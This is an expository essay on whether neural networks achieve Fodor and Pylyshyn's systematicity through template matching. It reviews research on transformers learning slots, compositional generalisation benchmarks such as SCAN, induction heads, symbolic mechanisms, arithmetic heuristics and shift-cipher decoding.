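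Their own explanation was that thoughts have parts. The thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving, and each symbol makes roughly the same contribution to every thought it appears in. Mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged. This also explains why people who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can make the same kind of inference about any other pair of statements.

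Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links. One could set the weights so that a network handled one of the sentences about John and Mary but not the other. Their argument assumes only that nobody has "punctuate competence", an ability to understand isolated sentences one at a time. It does not assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts, which a critic might deny.

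A look-up table gives its user that kind of competence. It may have a row for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". It has both only if someone entered both, and deleting one does not affect the other. Similarly, a tourist who has memorised a few sentences from a phrase book may know one of these sentences without being able to produce the other.

For the single pattern "X loves Y", a template better explains why people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Suppose the template specifies that X does the loving and Y receives it, and that any name can fill either slot. Understanding either sentence then depends on the same template, so a person gains or loses both abilities together.

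The template "X loves Y" doesn't explain systematic thought about seeing or chasing, though, because someone could have it without having "X sees Y". Someone could also have only the narrower template "John loves Y", and so be able to think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. A template theory of systematicity therefore has to add that, in people, any name fits any slot for names and one subject-verb-object pattern serves for all verbs of the same kind. Without this addition, template systems face the complaint that Fodor and Pylyshyn made about networks. Symbol systems face it too, since a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John" only as a subject.

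Templates also have to fit inside one another. "Anna thinks that John loves Mary" needs a template with a slot for a whole sentence, and another template has to supply that sentence. The result can then fill the slot S in "Bob doubts that S", and so on without limit. This requires applying templates repeatedly and keeping a record of the inner results, the same two abilities that make template systems universal.

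In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, use to classify tests of neural networks:

- **Weak:** the learner handles new combinations of words, but only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it understands "Mary loves John".
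- **Quasi:** the learner can also do this when one clause sits inside another.
- **Strong:** the learner handles words in positions where it has never met them, including inside other clauses.

Each level corresponds to a kind of template. A weakly systematic learner needs only slots with a list of the fillers it has seen in each. A quasi-systematic learner also needs templates that can nest inside one another. A strongly systematic learner needs slots that accept anything of the right kind, so that having met "daxy" only in "the daxy dog", it can understand "the dog is daxy". Hadley thought people come closest to the strong level.

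Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object in principle to a neural network that implemented a system of symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", connectionism is not an alternative to that theory. Defenders of templates can accept the second outcome, because a set of general templates that nest inside one another is much like a language of thought. The argument rules out matching whole stored cases, but it leaves open how a learner gets slots of the right generality.

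### Learning a slot from examples

One answer is that a learner can acquire a slot by seeing it filled in enough different ways. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for transformers.

In their definition, a template is a string of ordinary symbols and wildcards. A string matches the template if it can be produced by replacing each wildcard with a symbol, where different wildcards get different symbols and no wildcard gets a symbol that the template already contains. For example, if α and β are wildcards, QQRST matches the template ααβST. QQQST does not match, because α and β would both be Q, and neither does QQSST, because β would be S, which the template already contains.

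Each template has a numerical label. The model is trained on strings that match the templates and on the labels, sometimes with random errors added, but not on the templates themselves. It is then tested on symbols that did not appear in training. In the simplest task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. The training data might be AA and BB with +1, and AB and BA with −1. A model that has learned the difference between same and different should give +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

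Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks, an older type, fail this test however much data they get. In these networks, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and no part is designed to compare one symbol with another. Roughly speaking, the network classifies a new string by the symbols it shares with the training strings at each position. Neither CC nor CD shares any symbols with AA or AB, so the network has no basis for telling CC from CD. Marcus had made this criticism of neural networks in 1998.

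Transformers escape it because attention compares positions within the same string. "The two symbols match" is as true of CC as of AA. For any finite set of templates, no two of which fit the same string, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the error of a suitable transformer on any matching string is very likely to be at most

C × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ n) + C × √(1 ÷ ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure, and C depends on the task and the network's settings. The remaining quantity, ρ, measures how varied the fillings are. To find it, take the symbol most likely to turn up in a template's wildcards and divide 1 by its probability. With 1,000 equally common symbols, each turns up in αβ twice in a thousand times, so ρ is 500. With four symbols, ρ is only 2.

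Adding more examples made from the same symbols shrinks only the left-hand part of the formula. The right-hand part shrinks when the examples use more symbols, and is about sixteen times smaller with 1,000 symbols than with four. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that varied content helps a model learn a template.

The proof concerns a simplified transformer with one layer and unlimited width. Training adjusts only its final set of weights, and the others keep their random starting values. The theorem also does not give the size of C, and ordinary transformers needed a great deal of data even for very simple tasks. In one task, the model had to predict what a three-part program such as "a = 1; b = −1; print(a)" would print when the variable names were new.

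Boix-Adserà and colleagues then added one adjustable number to each attention head, which made it easier for the head to detect that two symbols are the same. This slight built-in preference for comparing symbols cut the data needed on several tasks by about a factor of ten.

Answering with a symbol is harder than recognising a pattern. Suppose the task is to repeat the input, and the training data are A → A, B → B and C → C. The right response to D is D, which was never a correct answer in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that in a transformer with only an attention layer, early training hardly improves the response to D if the network represents each symbol by a very long list of numbers. ELIZA can copy unfamiliar words because Weizenbaum built copying into the program. The transformer can learn to copy them too if each attention head has one more adjustable number.

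Together, the two changes also helped GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predict Wikipedia text slightly better, while adding only 288 parameters to its 117 million. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, fell from 64.0 to 60.5 on the smaller of two collections and from 16.8 to 16.4 on the larger.

The theorem explains how a network can acquire a slot that accepts symbols absent from its training data, which is part of what strong systematicity requires. It does not explain nesting, because each template has a fixed length, each wildcard holds a single symbol, and the network applies a template only once.

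### Fragments that can replace one another

Tasks with several steps need another approach. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching by what the training data give a learner reason to treat as interchangeable. Suppose a learner has seen three results:

- A B 1 → red
- C D 1 → red
- A B 2 → blue

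The fragments AB and CD gave the same result in the only context they share, the 1. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can predict that C D 2 is blue. It has no basis for predicting C D 3, because it has never seen A B 3 or any other fragment it could swap in.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and give the same result in each. In the example, k is 1. The coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs reachable from an observed input by a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage.

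This definition is more precise than the claim that everything a network does is a composition of heuristics. A program can compute the coverage from the data before anyone trains a model, so the definition makes falsifiable predictions.

To test them, Chang and colleagues used tasks with no other regularity to exploit. In their two-hop task, an input has three symbols, x₁, x₂ and x₃. One table converts x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate symbol, and another converts this symbol and x₃ into the answer. The model sees only the inputs and answers. The tables are random, so no hidden rule lets a learner guess a missing entry.

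With 50 symbols and training restricted to 70% of the entries in each table, about 61,000 inputs were usable. Chang and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on some of these and tested them on others. When k is 1, a sample of 5,000 was enough for the coverage to include every such test input, so an ideal learner that accepted a single shared context as sufficient evidence would have got them all right. The models needed about 20,000 examples to reach near-perfect accuracy.

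With 10,000 examples, the models learned earliest to answer the inputs supported by the most shared contexts. On inputs that needed an entry missing from training, their accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty. This isn't a failure of the models, since nobody can infer an entry in a random table without evidence of it.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this type needs. For n symbols, the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to n^c, where

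c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

A rough count gives the same exponent:

1. There are n² opening pairs and n intermediate symbols, so about n pairs lead to each intermediate symbol.
2. With N examples out of n³ possible inputs, each input is in the data with probability p = N/n³.
3. Two given pairs both occur with a given third symbol with probability p². They therefore share n × p² contexts on average, and if this number is small, the chance that they share k contexts is roughly (n × p²)^k.
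4. To join the n pairs that lead to one intermediate symbol into a single chain of swaps, each pair needs about one partner, so n × (n × p²)^k must be about 1.
5. Solving for N gives n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

If one shared context is enough, the learner needs about n² examples, where n is the number of symbols. No learner could manage with a lower exponent, because each opening pair has to appear at least once. If the learner requires two shared contexts, the exponent is 2.25. Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the data needed by almost five. For a three-step task, they measured 2.58, which means doubling the symbols required about six times as much data.

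Making the model bigger did not help, as the exponents stayed the same for versions of GPT-2 from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, which has a different design, also had an exponent within the predicted range for the two-hop task. This is good evidence that the limit comes from the data and the way these networks learn from it, at least for random tables.

### When one fact matters twice

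Swapping fragments works badly when part of the input affects the answer in more than one way. Suppose a parcel's contents and destination determine its customs band, and the band, destination and delivery speed determine its price. Two parcels in the same band are not interchangeable if one is going to Norway and the other to Japan, because the destination also affects the price directly. A learner that relies on swaps has to learn about each destination separately, although a person who knew about the bands would need to learn them only once.

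Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. They trained GPT-2 on up to 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 usable inputs for a task with this structure, but it still did not generalise fully under the training that had been enough for the two-hop task. The largest model did no better. After extremely long training, one model reached 96% accuracy, but internally it still represented the intermediate symbol separately for each value of the symbol that was used twice.

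People who think repeated template application is enough will object that these models had to answer without writing anything down. Chang and colleagues therefore also trained models to write the intermediate symbols before the answer. This lowered the exponent for the three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps then needed nearly the same amount of data. Writing the steps splits one long problem into several short ones. It reduced path ambiguity but did not remove it, because a model that has written the customs band can still treat "band 2, to Norway" and "band 2, to Japan" as unrelated cases.

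These limits apply to pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it, which is narrower than template matching. In the same/different task, the symbol C never occurs in training, so no chain of swaps can reach CC. When the transformers of Boix-Adserà and colleagues label CC correctly, they are not pattern matching by Chang and colleagues' definition, but they are matching a template with two slots in the ordinary sense.

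Chang and colleagues accept that a learner can generalise outside the coverage. For example, it might notice that an operation gives the same result in either order, or that two steps of a problem use the same operation. A template with open slots can express the first regularity as "if X with Y gives Z, then Y with X gives Z", and a rewriting system uses the second whenever it applies one template in two places. Chang and colleagues also mention the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "B is a parent of A" fails to infer "A is a child of B". With the single template "X is a parent of Y, so Y is a child of X", a system could make this inference for every family.

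A template system can therefore do what a stock of observed swaps cannot, if it has the right open templates. The experiments with random tables could not show whether networks learn such templates, because the tables contained none.

### Learning to jump

SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity*, does have such templates. It consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. A few templates generate the whole language:

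- "X twice" means do X and then do X again;
- "X after Y" means do Y and then X;
- "X left" means turn left and then do X.

Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. One division was random. In another, the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training. In a third, the network saw one word only by itself during training. For instance, it learned "jump" and "run twice", then had to carry out "jump twice".

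Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, a type that came before transformers. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these networks were almost perfect on the random division and very poor on the other two. But a weakly systematic learner could also have passed the random division. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had appeared inside the training commands, about eight times on average.

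Transformers do not solve the problem by themselves. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer trained on SCAN got 99.9% of commands right on the random division, 13.6% on the longer sequences and 0.4% on the new uses of "jump". It had seen "jump" only on its own in training, and it had not learned that a slot that takes one action can take any of them.

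Nouha Dziri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about much larger models in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using tasks such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles. They drew each problem as a graph of its steps and argued that models often succeed by matching parts of the graph to parts seen in training, and that errors accumulate as the graph grows. The finding concerns the models of 2023 and their training. After training on worked steps, Malach's much smaller network multiplied four-digit numbers well.

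Noviello and colleagues got a small transformer to succeed on SCAN by having it apply templates repeatedly. Their system, MIRAGE, gives the transformer a list of templates and a command. The transformer picks the templates that apply to the innermost parts of the command. An ordinary program then replaces each of these parts with a placeholder and records what the placeholder stands for. These steps repeat on the shortened command until there is nothing left to break down, and then the program unpacks the placeholders.

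For "jump twice after walk left", the system would first replace "jump twice" with a placeholder P and "walk left" with Q. This would leave "P after Q", which means Q and then P. Expanding the placeholders would give turn left, walk, jump, jump.

MIRAGE got more than 99% right on every division of SCAN, with a transformer of only 1.19 million parameters that had trained on randomly generated languages and never on SCAN itself. Noviello and colleagues also took parts of the system away to see which ones mattered:

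- When the transformer had to break down the whole command in one pass, it did not learn to generalise.
- Without information about which templates take priority, accuracy fell to 71.9%. If "after" applied first in the example, the command would become "walk left jump twice", and "twice" might then apply to too much.
- When small errors in the templates shifted where their slots began or ended, accuracy fell to less than 0.1%.

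This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated template application can produce systematic behaviour where single-pass matching does not. But the test was easier than the one ordinary transformers face, because MIRAGE started with a complete and correct list of templates. A transformer trained on SCAN and given the same list did no better on "jump", scoring 0.03%, so having the templates is not enough for a network that has not learned to use them.

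Noviello and colleagues also describe two ways of finding the templates. The first method lines up pairs of examples, treats what they share as the fixed part, and puts slots where they differ. "Walk twice" and "look twice" would give "X twice". This method keeps a template only if the template works for every example that supports it. The second method tries simple templates one after another and keeps those that correct errors without causing new ones. Both methods show that a program can derive slots from examples. They also rely on the assumption, made in advance, that the rules are short templates, which is true of SCAN because its designers wrote the rules that way.

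### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, argue that a network can be as systematic as people if it is trained to be. They tried to teach a network the skill of working out rules by training it on thousands of tiny languages instead of one, a method called meta-learning for compositionality.

Each language, or episode, has up to eight nonsense words and six colours. Some of the words name colours, and others name operations on the words around them. In one episode, "fep" means that the preceding part happens twice, and "gazzer" that it happens three times. A standard transformer sees some phrases with their colour sequences and has to translate new phrases. The words mean something else in the next episode, so the transformer can reuse only its method of working out meanings.

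Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, doubt that the network learned such a method. Each language has three operations. Woydt and colleagues compared the 200 validation languages with the 100,000 training languages, ignoring which words named the operations and which colours went with which words. For 179 of the 200, at least one training language had the same three operations. The network might therefore have memorised sets of operations and used the examples only to work out which word went with which operation.

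If so, it was matching a template at a higher level, with the operations as the fixed part and the words as slots. That would still be more than a look-up table can do, because the vocabulary is new each time. People who take such a test also already know what it means to do something twice. But matching this kind of template would be much less than discovering an unfamiliar rule, and Lake and Baroni say their network generalises only to new combinations of rules from the training set. Comparing its accuracy on the 21 new combinations and the 179 old ones would help show how much it relied on memory.

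Woydt and colleagues also reran the trained network, giving it each test phrase ten times. Its three lowest episode scores were 41%, 52% and 54% correct. In the lowest-scoring episode, it kept confusing "fep" with "gazzer". The only example of "fep" also contained "gazzer", but other examples made it clear what "gazzer" meant, so a careful reader would have suspected that the two words differed.

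Three bad episodes chosen from 200 are weak evidence of how the network usually performs. They matter more for Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, because a mind whose grasp of "twice" depends on which examples it saw is not systematic in their sense. Woydt and colleagues blame the failures on the network having to answer in one go, without checking its guess against the examples. They want models that propose rules, test them and correct them, and they regard recent reasoning models as progress towards this. The network could also read at most ten words and write at most eight colours, which left little room to test deep nesting.

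In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend neural networks more broadly. They argue that networks now do about as well as people when both face the same tests, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn overestimated people. Like language models, people judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion. On tests with invented languages, networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people often use shortcuts.

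They also cite evidence that language models go beyond stored sentences. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. GPT-2 can't have produced these by copying whole sentence patterns, but it could have assembled them from smaller patterns, as nested templates would.

Griffiths and colleagues concede that a gap remains. Spelling mistakes or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and language models train on trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. They also accept that perfectly systematic training data do not make a network generalise systematically, which in their view takes the right kind of practice.

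Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic rules describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe how it solves the problem approximately. If they are right, exact templates describe well what people are aiming at when they understand "Mary loves John", but not the process in their heads. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that we still need an explanation of why the approximation comes so close. Griffiths and colleagues can point to training on language that is itself systematic, together with practice at combining its parts.

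### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the structure of thoughts, but most of these tests measure only answers. Vegner and colleagues consider this mismatch the main source of confusion in the debate. A system can give systematic answers for the wrong reasons. In one classic task, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals that seemed to understand sameness were in fact responding to how varied each set was.

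SCAN has the same weakness. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues report that a network can do well on it with simple modelling tricks that require no structured representations.

A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. In COGS, another test, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Researchers later removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed how they numbered the variables, without changing what any formula meant. The same types of model then did much better on sentences with new structures, so part of their apparent failure to generalise was trouble with the notation.

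Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to look inside models as well as at their answers. They find the evidence so far mixed. Some networks contain what look like reusable parts for tying a name to its role, but this does not prove that the networks rely on them.

For large language models, even the behavioural question is hard to settle. A test of strong systematicity has to use words in positions where they never appeared in the learner's training data, and outsiders do not know what that data contains. A model that correctly interprets "the fox chased the dog" may have been trained on that sentence many times. Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers have trained themselves.

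Speed of learning is another test. Someone who knows 20 names and has a general template for "X loves Y" can understand 380 sentences about one person loving another. Learning one more name adds 40 sentences at once. A learner without general slots would need many more examples to understand all 40. Vegner and colleagues say that the data a systematic learner needs should grow only in proportion to the number of concepts, while a learner with no systematicity should need exponentially more. They cite a study of image generators in which the number of training steps needed to learn a new combination of features rose exponentially with its distance from familiar ones. Those networks eventually produced new combinations, but only after extra training that a learner with general slots would not need.

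## Whether trained models use stored cases or general procedures

Researchers who have a model's parameters can find out how it reached an answer by looking at the numbers it calculates along the way, changing some of them, and seeing how the answer changes.

### Altering a model to test a mechanism

Each layer of a transformer has several parallel attention heads, each with its own learned measure of match. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. A circuit is the set of heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance on a particular task.

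Researchers can study a circuit by training a small classifier to read the answer from the network's internal numbers, but a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models to count the letters in words and found that the models often computed the right number internally but failed to output it.

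Interventions provide better evidence. In ablation, researchers disable some parts of the network, for example by setting their outputs to zero. If accuracy falls much more than when they disable a similar number of other parts, the model was relying on those parts.

Researchers use patching to test whether a part of a model affects its answer. They run the model on two prompts and copy the part's output from one run into the other. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". If copying an attention head's output from the addition run into the subtraction run makes the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that head affects the answer.

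### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a simple template that transformers learn. If A B occurs in a text and A occurs again later, an attention head called an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. These heads are named by analogy with inductive reasoning, because they predict that what followed A before will follow it again.

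In a small model, this takes two layers. Given the sequence A B C A B:

1. A head in the first layer gives each position information about the token before it, so the position of C now records that C came after B.
2. At the final B, an induction head in the second layer looks for a position with a record of an earlier B, and finds C.
3. The induction head makes C more likely as the next token.

An induction head follows the template "if X Y came earlier and the text now ends in X, write Y". Any token can fill either slot, so the head can repeat a random sequence that never occurred in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how a simplified transformer learns this template and finds that the training time grows with the square of the context length.

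Ablation confirms that models use induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial sequences from patterns earlier in the prompt. Without their induction heads, the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

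The learned template is not perfectly reliable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that standard models with 1.7 billion parameters got worse at repeating random sequences as the distance between the two copies grew. Models with a component built for copying repeated them almost perfectly, even though the rest of the network had far fewer induction heads.

Olsson and her colleagues also argued that induction heads play a major role in learning from a prompt in general, including in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, which makes this claim harder to establish. The basic template also fails when the last token has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

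### Patterns made of variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that needs more than literal copying. A prompt contains two complete lines of random tokens and one unfinished line:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The first two lines follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". If they had followed ABB, it would have been "ixe". The tokens are arbitrary, so associations between them don't help. Gary Marcus and his colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of the problems right.

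Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves these problems in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third token of each complete line with the first two. They record A if it matches the first and B if it matches the second. They pass on the position of the match, and mostly leave out which token it was.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict the next variable. Both complete lines ended in A, so the third should too.
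3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that stands for A in the unfinished line, which is "ks".

To test this, they patched between pairs of prompts like the one above and this one:

- ilege, iac, iac
- yi, ptest, ptest
- ixe, ks, …

This prompt follows ABB, but its answer is also "ks", and its complete lines end in the same tokens as before. If a head carries only the literal token, copying its output from this prompt into the first should change nothing. If the head carries the variable B, the copy should push the model towards "ixe", the second token of the first prompt's unfinished line. Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, that shift would be hard to explain as the transfer of a stored answer.

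Patching had this effect in early layers at the end of each complete line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Another test kept the pattern the same but swapped the tokens in the unfinished line, and showed that heads in late layers carry the literal token.

In the first version of the paper, which covered only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads they had identified. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. In a control test, it reached zero only after they had disabled almost every head in the model. The heads that predict variables were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, since scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13.

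The later version covers 13 models from four families and adds two kinds of analogy problem. The evidence for the three stages was strong in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families but mixed in GPT-2. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues say the GPT-2 models had low accuracy and rarely developed symbol abstraction heads. This fits the idea that models need such heads to do the task well, though the GPT-2 models are also older and smaller.

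The mechanism is template matching with variables. ABA is a pattern of slots that the model recognises in the examples and fills with new tokens. The model doesn't retrieve a whole stored case, because it has none for "ks" and "ixe". Yang and colleagues think their results conflict with descriptions of language models as "stochastic parrots" or engines for approximate retrieval. They also think the results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that human thought needs some form of symbol processing, although they reject the idea that this processing has to be innate. A defender of templates can accept all of this, because each stage works by matching.

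The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contain traces of the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces may be why a problem's content can affect how well a model reasons about it. According to the slides, different tasks may also involve different heads. If so, a model could have many small systems for handling variables instead of a single general one.

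The induction in this task is also much simpler than Mendel's, because the model only has to work out which of two earlier tokens the third one repeats.

### Varied data and new mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out why such mechanisms develop. They used the same two patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, the networks stored the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of their activations. A further operation that depended on the pattern then moved the correct token to where the network would output it.

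To measure how much a network relied on variables, Li and Webb subtracted the average pattern for one variable from the network's activations at the third token and added the average pattern for the other. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

Varied training data raised the flip rate, from about 0% after training on 200 different examples to 100% after training on 100,000. In another experiment, the rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules the network had to learn from two to ten raised the rate to 95%. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Harma likewise found that a transformer with just two layers could learn an abstract template from many examples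 of it.

Li and Webb's most informative experiment gave the networks a shortcut. In training, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, so the third token's identity could reveal the pattern. Networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests no matter how many tokens were restricted this way. But the flip rate fell from 98% when no tokens were restricted to nearly 0% when all were, so the networks were getting the same scores by different methods.

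When Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the restricted tokens, networks with a small vocabulary that had trained only on such tokens failed, while networks with a larger vocabulary passed. Some networks with small vocabularies and no restricted tokens first relied on statistics about individual tokens, and developed variables only after training long past the point where they could do the task.

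The design of the network mattered less. Even a fully connected network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This need not contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that such networks can't apply a template to symbols that never occurred in training. Li and Webb drew the tokens for each prompt from a fixed vocabulary, so the network had probably seen each of them before.

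### Adding numbers with many small rules

The evidence from arithmetic is less clear. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. In these models, a number such as 226 is a single token.

When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads bring together information about the two numbers and the operator at the end of the prompt. Neurons in the later layers then produce the answer. For each operation, most of their contribution comes from about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's total.

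Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these.

Several neurons together can narrow down the answer, though no single one determines it. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three conditions. The model adds up the support for each number and outputs the one with the most, even if some neurons fail to respond.

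Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems they applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Disabling neurons of several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more. On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few rules. But the neurons that applied to the problems it got wrong gave slightly less support to the right answer.

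Nikankin and colleagues call a language model's set of arithmetic rules a "bag of heuristics", because it is neither a table of memorised sums nor the method children learn at school. They followed the training of Pythia-6.9B and found that it built up its rules gradually, with no sign that it had used a different method first.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined it using attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the model. According to a review of the paper, Claude added numbers using learned rules and features that work like entries in a look-up table. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers that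 end in 5.

This entry is also a template with slots, because it applies to 36 + 59 as well as to 6 + 9. Children who add in columns use the same fact, usually from memory. Column addition is a procedure because they combine such facts in a fixed order, working from right to left and carrying from each column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues found no such order in how their models combined rules, although some neurons do pass information about one number to later layers.

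Other evidence suggests that models sometimes keep track of a calculation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that models doing multi-digit arithmetic form discrete internal representations of the calculation's state. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models that read one digit at a time, since column addition depends on separating the digits. Their models also had to answer in one pass. Hou and colleagues trained transformers to write out each step, and these models added numbers twice as long as those in their training data.

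The two findings are compatible. Both studies include Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which seem to use variables for ABA patterns but many narrow rules for sums. We can't tell whether a model has a general procedure for one task from how it handles another.

### Decoding shifted letters

A study of shift ciphers separated memory from computation without looking inside the models. A shift of 3, for example, turns CAT into FDW, which the reader decodes by moving each letter back three places.

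Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on seven-letter strings with every shift from 1 to 25. Some strings were ordinary words, such as "shrines", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". The models wrote out their decoding one letter at a time. Each possible method predicts a different pattern of results:

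| Method | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact rules | Perfect at every shift |
| Rules with a chance of error at each step | Lower when decoding takes more steps |
| Memory of familiar ciphers | Higher at common shifts |
| Guessing probable answers | Higher for ordinary words |

A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It is also the hardest to work out step by step. A shift of 25 takes only one step if the reader moves forwards instead of backwards, but 13 takes thirteen steps in either direction. Accuracy nevertheless peaked at 13, which suggests recall from memory.

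At other shifts, accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 towards 12 and recovered as it approached 25. Errors in a step-by-step process would produce this pattern. If each one-place move had a 2% chance of going wrong, and any error spoiled the answer, a reader would decode about 87% of seven-letter words at a shift of 1 but only 18% at a shift of 12. Memory could explain good results at 1 and 3, which are common in tutorials, but it doesn't explain the recovery near 25.

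GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it was computing. With a shift of 22, moving a letter either 22 places back or 4 places forward gives the correct answer. GPT-4 sometimes moved it 4 places back, which is the right distance for the shorter route but the wrong direction.

Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings but only 26% of the least probable. It sometimes wrote the wrong letters and still gave the right word; it might decode the letters as S, T, A, Z and then answer "stay". This happened with 55 of the 100 most probable strings at a shift of 13, compared with 34 at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at a shift of 13 the model could also use memory to go straight from the coded word to the answer.

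GPT-4 did almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. A fully general procedure would have worked equally well on both. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as it had without a chain of thought. This supports the view that repeated matching needs a record of intermediate results.

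The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact scores probably don't apply to current ones.

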